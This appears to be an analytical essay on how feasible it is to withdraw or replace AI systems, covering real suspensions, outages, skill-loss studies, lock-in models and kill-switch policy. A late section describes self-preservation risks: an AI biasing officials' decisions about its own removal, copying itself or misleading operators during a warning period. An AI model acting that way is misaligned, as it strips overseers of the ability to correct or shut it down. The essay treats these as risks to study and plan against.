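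If 100,000 foreign nationals had been using the models, a check that caught 99 percent of them would still have left 1,000 with access, in violation of the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. A company that already had such controls could have obeyed the same order while keeping many of its customers.

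The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Anthropic's older models, which kept working throughout. They had been using those models four days earlier, so few could have built much around the new one. There seems to be no good public measure of the work they lost, and three days of use would be a poor baseline for one. The episode shows that a company can switch off its most advanced model within hours, but it would have been a much better test of dependence if the model had been a year old and Anthropic had already retired its predecessors.

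### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after its launch. The regulator objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used the public activity of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

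(Italian output after − Italian output before) − (other output after − other output before).

Suppose Italian programmers went from ten units of output a day to four, while others went from ten to nine. The ban's estimated effect would be a loss of five units a day, because something else accounts for the one unit that both groups lost. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

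Kreitmeir and Raschky found that during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days, then recovered. The total loss was about one working day per programmer. They also found a sharp rise in the use of tools that hide a user's location to get around internet blocks. The recovery therefore isn't evidence that programmers learned to work without ChatGPT, because some of them were soon using it again.

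The size of the drop is hard to believe. If programmers who didn't use ChatGPT were unaffected, output could halve only if users had been producing at least half of it, and if their share was exactly half, they would have had to stop work completely. Users are unlikely to have had so large a share so soon after ChatGPT's launch. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

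The second paper is more convincing because its sample is much larger and it also measures quality. Neither is strong evidence about programmers in 2026, who use far more capable tools for far more of their work. The ban also covered only one product, so Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot.

### Users who wanted the old model back

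OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o failed for a different reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning, forcing users onto a model it considered better. Many users immediately objected, and some described losing a companion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within a week.

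Replacement time was zero by OpenAI's standards, because GPT-5 was already running and could do the same tasks. But for people attached to GPT-4o's manner, GPT-5 was not a substitute. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because of the model's flattery, so a quality that worried the company was probably part of what users missed. A measure of dependence that counts only lost output would not have included this attachment.

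The reversal was temporary. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Nearly everyone had switched to newer models during the six extra months when both old and new were available, which made the withdrawal feasible.

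### A few hours offline

Ordinary outages are the most frequent interruptions. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses incident records for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Failures at both companies followed weekly and monthly patterns. The records don't show what users did while the services were down.

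Stock market data can show the effects of short AI outages because trading is recorded minute by minute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just published news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and traded less when they couldn't. The timing of an outage has little to do with any one company's shares, so the outages probably caused the drop.

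However, outages are a poor guide to longer withdrawals. During an outage, an investor may delay a trade until ChatGPT returns, and a programmer can spend an hour on email. Over a month, postponed work would pile up, but people would also have time to find another tool or method. The loss during a single hour could therefore be larger or smaller than the average hourly loss in a long withdrawal.

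Some outages have affected several suppliers at once. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble on the morning of 4 June 2024, and observers suspected that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A firm's plan to switch to another supplier would have been of little use that day if that supplier also relied on Cloudflare.

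### What users still had

| Interruption | Kind of exit | Notice | Length | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Supplier substitution | About 7 months | Still in force | Claude until the switch, then rival models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Version rollback | Hours at most | About 19 days | Older Claude models and rivals |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Supplier substitution, often evaded | Almost none | 4 weeks | Rival chatbots, or ChatGPT through a workaround |
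| GPT-4o in August 2025 | Forced upgrade, then a rollback | None | Under a week for paying users | GPT-5 |
| Ordinary outages | Temporary loss of a supplier | None | Usually hours | Usually a rival |

None of these cases was a class withdrawal. In every case that lasted more than a few hours, people could use another model of the same kind, so the cases are weak evidence of how an organisation would manage without any such AI. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel came closest to that situation, but nobody published how much slower they were.

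Judging by Sankar's own figures, a class withdrawal might be quite different. He said that 50 people used to need two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can now do the planning in four hours. A retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in the war with Iran. To plan on that scale every day by the old method, the military would need 700 people in 14 teams of 50, with one team starting a new two-week plan each morning.

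The Pentagon could probably find 700 people to do the work by hand, if they still knew how. But each plan would take two weeks, and many of the targets would have moved by then.

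## Do people keep the ability to work without AI?

An organisation that gives up AI needs people who can do the work unaided, and it can run short of them even if its use of AI never changes. Suppose an AI system does half of an insurance office's work every year, so dependence stays at 0.5. In the first year, all the staff have done that work by hand and could return to it within a week or two. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and newcomers learn only the AI-assisted version, then after ten years only 35 percent of the staff will have done the work by hand, and they will be out of practice. Replacement time will have grown from weeks to the time needed to train most of the office. American states had a similar problem in 2020, when they sought retired COBOL programmers.

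Replacing AI with people will usually take longer if newcomers never learned the skill than if experienced people lost it, because a refresher course is usually much shorter than training from scratch.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date determined whether an examination used the tool, so doctors still did many without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 648 of these unaided examinations with 795 from the three months before the clinics introduced the tool.

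The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an interview with The Hospitalist, the researchers said that detection rates fell for most of the doctors, and fell further in clinics that had started with higher rates. Chance alone could explain the larger drop in those clinics, since a clinic that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

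The overall drop could have causes other than AI, because the study compared two periods and did not assign patients to them at random. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. Workload is harder to rule out. The second period had at least 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or in a hurry.

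The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after it. Three got better and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Most of that remaining gain disappears once the analysis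 accounts for which doctor did each examination, because three doctors with below-average detection rates did very few in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after AI is gone, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. That would be good news for withdrawal, but the trial is only weak evidence for it:

- The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.
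- The trial ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed were probably mostly small.
- The margin of error for the experienced group still allows a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when AI is absent or wrong. Patients may well benefit from the change, but a hospital that had to withdraw the AI would still need doctors who can spot growths without it. Three of the Polish study's researchers replied to this letter and other critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

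### Learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored about 4 points lower on the quiz, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The gap in scores appeared even among programmers with at least seven years' experience.

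Nobody in this experiment lost a skill, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, while four who let it write all the code averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what months of such work would do.

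*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand school students practised mathematics, some with GPT-4. Those given GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without it, but 17 percent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints did less harm.

But learning with AI can also work well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who had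 asked the AI for explanations kept most of their test advantage, while those who had let it write for them had no advantage when they wrote another essay unaided.

The average effect on learning was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations, across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes compared. They cite one by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. If that is typical, AI may help people build on a skill more than it helps them acquire one. However, a Polish study of only six doctors suggests that AI can help beginners too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that those who had trained with AI did better in the colonoscopies they later performed themselves.

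People can perform worse without AI after using it for only a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then took it away without warning. This group solved 71 percent of the next three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so they had probably missed the practice or lost patience. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so an employee whose job was at stake would have more reason to persist.

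Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people on the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Those whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except among people who had reached elite contests. These contests can test people without AI, which may give them a reason to keep practising, or the contests may select people who practise anyway.

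### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026), Park, Kim and Han try to calculate when lost practice causes human capability to collapse. Their model has two variables that change over time: human capability (H), from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (D). The AI's capability compared with a human expert's (K) stays fixed.

Rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

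Rate of change of D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate more. The small number ε lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others are delegating (δ). Losing skill therefore leads people to delegate more, which causes further loss.

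Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of K, the AI's capability. The people's average capability ended above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. They call the point of steepest decline, at about 0.85, the critical capability K*. They estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI's exam scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023.

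This threshold comes from the equations, not from observation. The data supply mainly the forgetting speeds. For example, the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21 percent of its starting value, which the paper treats as 12 weeks of forgetting, so

β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 ≈ 0.02 per week.

Matching one result with one adjustable number doesn't test the model, because such a match is always possible. The paper also treats the 17 percent gap among Bastani's students as forgetting, though many of them had probably never learned the material.

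The model closely fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. But those scores predate ChatGPT, and the fit uses internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. It also uses only the first equation, which does not contain K, so it can't support a threshold in K. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, K*, which they describe as a hypothesis.

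The paper's claims about recovery are stronger than its equations support. It says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that going from zero to half capability without AI would take about 2,000 time units. With the baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01), the first equation gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8.

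In the model, people can recover capability faster than they lose it. If they delegate everything, capability takes 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01. If they then lose the AI completely, capability returns to 0.8 in about 105 units. The baseline doesn't specify the length of a unit, so recovery would take about two years if a unit is a week, or almost nine if it is a month.

The model also predicts what happens if people must do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, the results are:

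| Share of tasks reserved for AI-free work | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the paper's simulations, reserving a fifth of tasks roughly doubles the capability people keep. The summary's phrase "preserves 92% more capability" refers to this increase, and doesn't mean that people keep 92 percent of their capability. Capability still stays well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, and only the 40 percent rule raises it above that. The direction of the effect is plausible, since practice generally maintains skill, but nobody has tested the percentages in a workplace. In the same simulations, AI outages also preserve capability by forcing people to practise.

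### Why documents are not enough

An organisation that writes down its old methods may still lose the ability to use them. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that written records would not be enough to preserve the ability to design nuclear weapons, which could gradually disappear. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. According to their definition in Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*, documents and other impersonal means cannot effectively store or transfer tacit knowledge. People have to learn it by doing the work, often alongside someone who already knows how.

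MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary in The Independent describes how physicists underestimated this kind of skill during the Second World War. The physicists expected the hard part of building a bomb to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had not expected to be difficult. If designers stopped designing and testing weapons and then retired, their successors would have the documents but no such experience.

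Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the factors that make disarmament harder to reverse. The same kind of loss would make AI harder to withdraw, because the knowledge people risk losing is how to manage without it.

Several countries have built nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so people can recreate the knowledge needed to build them if they have enough time and money. This suggests that a loss of skills would make AI take longer to replace, but that the loss would not be permanent. Bomb design is also secret and confined to a few laboratories, whereas a country that forgot how to do bookkeeping by hand would still have textbooks and many retired bookkeepers.

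AI may lead people to write down more of what they know. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that they were recording their unwritten knowledge as instructions and standards for AI. These notes could also help a human successor, though they leave out whatever the developers can't put into words.

AI may also reduce contact between junior and senior staff. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts described AI answering technical questions that junior developers used to take to experienced colleagues. The juniors still asked those colleagues about business rules and the overall design, which are probably harder to learn from a manual.

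### Keeping people in practice

Regular practice is the most direct way to preserve the ability to work without AI. The US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots do more manual flying during quiet parts of a flight. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. A hospital that measures only AI-assisted results could miss a decline in unaided skill.

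The lost output depends on whether the rule sets aside days or tasks for work without AI. Park and colleagues treat a fifth of tasks as equivalent to one AI-free day a week, but the two differ if AI makes people much faster. If AI makes them ten times faster, one AI-free day in five reduces the week's output by 18 percent, and people do only 2.4 percent of their tasks by hand. If they had to do a fifth of their tasks by hand, the same work would take 2.8 times as long as with AI alone. The slowdown from a task-based rule therefore grows as AI improves, which gives managers more reason to drop it.

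An organisation could instead keep a small group in practice and have them teach everyone else if it had to stop using AI. Suppose an office has 250 staff, and each person who can do the work by hand can train four others in three months. The whole office would be ready in six months if it started with ten such people and in nine months if it started with two, but if it had none, it would first have to find a teacher.

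## Do the historical lessons carry over to AI?

Skill loss makes both AI and older technologies harder to withdraw, but other features of AI have weaker historical parallels. For instance, people can download an AI model, unlike a phone mast, and an AI system could influence a decision to replace it, which a COBOL program could not. Some of these differences make AI easier to give up than the older technologies, and some make it harder.

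### Models that can stand in for each other

Rival language models all take in and produce ordinary text, so a program built to use one can often switch to another after modest changes. This is partly why the Pentagon replaced Claude in months, while BT has needed years to remove Huawei's equipment. It also helped that several competing AI companies wanted the Pentagon's business and already had models to offer.

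This is the best argument that giving up AI will be easier than giving up older technologies, but it applies only to switching suppliers. Developers train their models with similar methods on similar data, so competing models may share a dangerous fault that only withdrawing the whole class of models would remove.

### How fast dependence builds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through everyday work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in what AI can do from its use, which can change only as fast as people and organisations do. They think this slow spread will leave society time to adjust.

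Jan Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, but they are more pessimistic. *Gradual Disempowerment*, their 2025 paper, argues that people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in all three (summarised in Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). On this account, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes effectively irreversible without any sudden AI takeover.

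The two papers therefore disagree less about the speed of adoption than about what people will do with the time. The history of COBOL gives the pessimists some support. Dependence on it grew over fifty years, so system owners had plenty of time to prepare replacements, but many didn't. Slow adoption makes withdrawal easier only if someone spends the time and money on a fallback.

One advantage of fast adoption is that the people who did the work before AI are still there. In the earlier example of an insurance office that loses a tenth of its staff each year, 90 percent of the staff have done the work by hand one year after AI arrives, 73 percent after three years and 59 percent after five. An organisation that adopted AI quickly and found a serious problem within two or three years could still use most of its old skills. The Pentagon had come to rely on Claude quickly, and some of its staff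 could still go back to Excel.

### Does path dependence lead to one future?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and people lose control without resisting. He expects strikes, protests and political movements to push back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

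Jedlička uses path dependence to support this argument. Single decisions, such as the British law of 1846 that settled a conflict over railway gauges, have redirected whole industries. Early choices about AI, including whether developers release their models for download, may have similarly lasting effects. Because laws and institutions differ between the United States, Europe and China, he expects several paths instead of one worldwide slide into dependence.

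This is a fair reading of the theory. In Arthur's model, too, small early events decide which technology wins, so the outcome is hard to predict. But that unpredictability doesn't make a country's path any easier to leave. Britain could have chosen a different gauge in the 1840s, and changing it today would still mean rebuilding the railways.

The historical evidence that resistance works is mixed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers whose income depends on AI and who would have the money and political power to defend it. Hughes described similar groups around electricity systems. Resistance makes a smooth transition to dependence on AI less likely, but it could lead to a long political fight as easily as to withdrawal.

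### When everyone else is delegating

Competition can push people to rely on AI more than they would like. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the choice between checking an AI system's work and accepting it unchecked. In this prisoner's dilemma, two colleagues who both check are better off than two who both accept everything. But each does best by accepting everything while the other checks, so without rules or agreements both may stop checking.

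Hila then adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies. The benefit a person gets from delegating to AI is

U = P(n) / C + r × n.

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort involved and r the value of each other person who delegates. In Arthur's version, the part of the benefit that does not come from other users is fixed. In Hila's version, quality changes with adoption. It may rise at first, but it falls beyond some number of users because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

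An invented example shows why people might carry on anyway. Suppose that quality starts to fall once 100 people are delegating, when P is 8, C is 1 and r is 0.05. The benefit is then 8 + 5 = 13. Another 100 people join, and each lowers quality by 0.02. Quality has now fallen by a quarter, to 6, but delegating has become more attractive because the benefit has risen to 6 + 10 = 16.

This happens whenever the quality lost with each newcomer, divided by C, is smaller than r. If each newcomer lowered quality by 0.1 instead, the benefit would drop from 13 to 10.5 after 50 more people, and some might stop delegating. So lock-in is possible under the equation but not inevitable. Hila also describes a stable mixture in which a minority keeps checking, and thinks that audits and disclosure rules could change the incentives. In a withdrawal, that minority would be useful because they could still judge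 the work.

The model cannot supply the threshold that is missing from the historical cases. Hila does not say how many users it takes for quality to begin to fall, and has not tested the equation against data. Like Arthur's original, the model explains why people adopt something but has no term for the cost of leaving.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for every customer within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. AI systems run this way are far easier to stop than IPv4, which thousands of separate networks operate. Open-weight models are harder to stop because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download a copy and run it independently.

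In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This makes it much harder to find every copy of a model than to find the radios on a carrier's masts.

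Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the chairmen warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, however, the chairmen use those figures to describe the general pattern with earlier Chinese technology. They write that replacing AI models specifically "can take months of work".

Months is a more plausible estimate than years for one company that knows where its models are. It fits the Pentagon's experience, and the American removal of Huawei equipment was slow partly because Congress underfunded it for years. Removal across the whole economy could still take years, since finding the last copies may take much longer than replacing them. The chairmen also want to discourage companies from adopting these models, which gives them a reason to stress how hard removal would be.

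Downloaded copies of a model can also protect their users. A company with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has to obey a government order. The same independence makes the copy difficult for a government to withdraw. Nor can governments wait for model files to wear out, as they could with old refrigerators containing CFCs, although owners may want newer models.

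### Britain rejects a kill switch

By September 2026, members of both houses of the British parliament had proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. Computer Weekly describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in response to any "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security.

The UK government rejected a kill switch for AI on 11 September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about advanced AI, agreed that a British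 switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

That argument is about where the danger comes from and has little bearing on how much Britain depends on AI. It is convincing for an attack launched from abroad but much weaker for a faulty system inside a British hospital or power company, where switching the system off would help whatever other countries did. Removing Huawei equipment likewise protected British networks even though other countries kept theirs.

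A national order might also fail to reach the whole system. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, notes that an AI application may depend on a chain of cloud companies, model developers and data suppliers in several countries. A British order could stop one part while the software controlling it ran elsewhere. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

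NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the American order concerning Fable 5 took the model away from British users without warning. The United States could do this because Anthropic is an American company, so the number of parties that must act to withdraw a model depends on who gives the order. One government and one company may be enough to withdraw a closed model worldwide, but no single government could withdraw a model that people everywhere have downloaded.

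A country deciding whether to withdraw a whole class of AI would also worry about falling behind countries that kept it. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules eased a similar problem with CFCs, but such rules would be harder to enforce for AI, because customs officers could inspect chemical shipments, while a model can cross a border as a file. Large data centres are easier to find than files, so an agreement limiting those centres might be easier to enforce than a ban on existing models.

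### Can AI help to build its own replacement?

AI can write much of the software needed to replace an AI system, just as it can help translate COBOL. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes AI agents that plan, write and test software, then use the results to decide what to do next. If such agents rewrote a company's prompts for a new model and checked its answers, the company could change suppliers considerably faster.

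AI systems could even help with class withdrawal, provided they finish the work before the deadline. A bank might use AI to turn its fraud checks into ordinary rules that people can read, then keep using those rules after switching the AI off. The rules would probably catch less fraud, but they would keep working.

But this help disappears in an emergency. The COBOL replacement in the earlier example took 22 months with AI, but it would take 60 months again if the government banned AI on the first day. An estimate of replacement time that assumes AI help is valid only for a phased exit, or for a hazard that leaves other models safe to use.

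People would also have to maintain whatever the AI had built. Schieferdecker notes that AI agents constantly produce plans, notes and draft code, some of which they overwrite or discard. An engineer who took over might find a working program but no record of why it works that way.

### A system that could influence its own removal

Companies have long lobbied to protect their products, and DuPont fought limits on CFCs for years. Unlike CFCs, a dangerous AI system might itself bias the decision about whether to remove it, because officials may use it to estimate the cost of withdrawal, summarise the evidence or draft the options. If its answers favoured keeping it in use, the officials might never notice.

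A system wouldn't need to be hostile for this to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that staying in operation can help an AI system complete almost any task, so a system might favour it even if nobody made that a goal. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI will necessarily resist being switched off. Even without planning, a system could affect whether it is withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users protested because they were attached to it, and OpenAI brought it back.

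None of the withdrawals so far shows an AI system successfully influencing the decision. Claude was withdrawn from the Pentagon, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. This is weak reassurance, because neither model was removed for trying to influence its own removal, and subtle influence would be hard to detect.

A firm can safely keep a trusted coding assistant running for six months while staff prepare to withdraw it. But if a system might copy itself or mislead its operators, a long warning time could do harm by giving it six months in which to do so. As with bank resolution plans, people would need to prepare early, building the fallback and estimating the cost of withdrawal before anyone suspects a particular system, and without using that system.

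Sienicki and Sienicki add that operators don't always need to understand a problem before they act, because automatic limits can stop a system on a warning sign alone. But stopping the system does not undo what people have already done on its advice, so much of the damage may remain if the system is stopped late.

### A coding assistant and a payment system

The working model can show how much these differences matter, although the inputs below are invented. Its rule compares the time needed to return to an acceptable level with warning time plus tolerable interruption. If recovery is steady, the time needed is

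T = R × (1 − a / (d × (1 − f))),

where R (time to full recovery), d (dependence) and f (the part that other means cover at once) are as before, and a is the drop in output that users would accept. If the initial drop, d × (1 − f), is already smaller than a, then T is zero.

Suppose a firm has to change its coding assistant, and 40 percent of its programming output depends on that assistant. Staff could cover half of this by hand. Restoring the rest with a rival product would take two months, including security checks. The firm can accept 5 percent less output, has three months' notice and could put up with half a month of disruption.

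| The firm's situation | Months needed | Months available | Rule met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Dependence of 80% instead of 40% | 1.75 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Nobody can cover by hand | 1.75 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Rival is short of capacity, so R is 6 months | 4.5 | 3.5 | No |
| No notice | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |

Doubling dependence hardly changes the result. The firm is in trouble only if the rival can't take it on quickly or if the firm gets no notice. Even with no notice, the earlier formula gives a loss of 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.2 months of output, or about four working days, which most firms would survive.

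Now take a country that gives up AI in customer payments. Ordinary software still moves the money, but AI screens payments for fraud, checks customers' identities and handles disputes. Suppose that 60 percent of payments depend on this work and that staff and older software could immediately handle 30 percent of those payments. Full recovery takes three years because every bank must hire people and rebuild its checks. Users accept a 5 percent drop in payments, the government gives a year's notice, and the tolerable interruption is one day.

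| The country's situation | Months needed | Months available | Rule met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 32 | 12 | No |
| Dependence of 30% instead of 60% | 27 | 12 | No |
| Full recovery in 18 months instead of 36 | 16 | 12 | No |
| Two years' notice | 32 | 24 | No |
| Tolerable interruption of a week | 32 | 12 | No |
| Fallback covers 90% instead of 30% | 6 | 12 | Yes |

An immediate stop would lose the equivalent of 7.5 months of normal payments. With a year's notice, the total loss would be about 3.4 months, and 28 percent of payments would still fail on the day of the switch-off. No government would choose either option. The country can't shorten the work by buying a rival's AI, because the whole class of AI is being withdrawn.

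Halving the recovery time helps much more than halving dependence, but it isn't enough by itself to meet the rule. The fallback row meets it partly because it makes a larger change than the other rows. Raising the fallback from 30 to 80 percent cuts the time needed from 32 months to 21, and the next ten percentage points cut it to 6. A fallback therefore gives little protection until it covers almost everything, at which point it can make the withdrawal feasible.

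These results assume that recovery is steady. If banks spent the first year recruiting and restored nothing, a year's notice would not help. The 5 percent tolerance may also be too high if the failed payments are wages. The country could instead limit its dependence on AI from the start. With the original fallback, it would meet the rule if no more than about 11 percent of payments relied on AI.

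### Measuring before the emergency

An organisation can measure some of these inputs by switching AI off for a while and timing the work. Suppose an insurer does this for ten of its twenty claims teams, chosen at random, and those ten teams settle 65 claims for every 100 that the others settle. The initial drop is then 35 percent. This measures d × (1 − f) directly, without separate estimates of how much work depends on AI and how much of it staff could cover.

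A longer exercise also gives some idea of how long recovery would take. If the gap shrinks from 35 to 28 percent in four weeks, it has closed by a fifth, and at that rate full recovery would take 20 weeks in total. It could easily take longer, because teams tend to make the easiest improvements first. The insurer should count mistakes as well as claims, since staff under pressure may keep up their speed by checking less.

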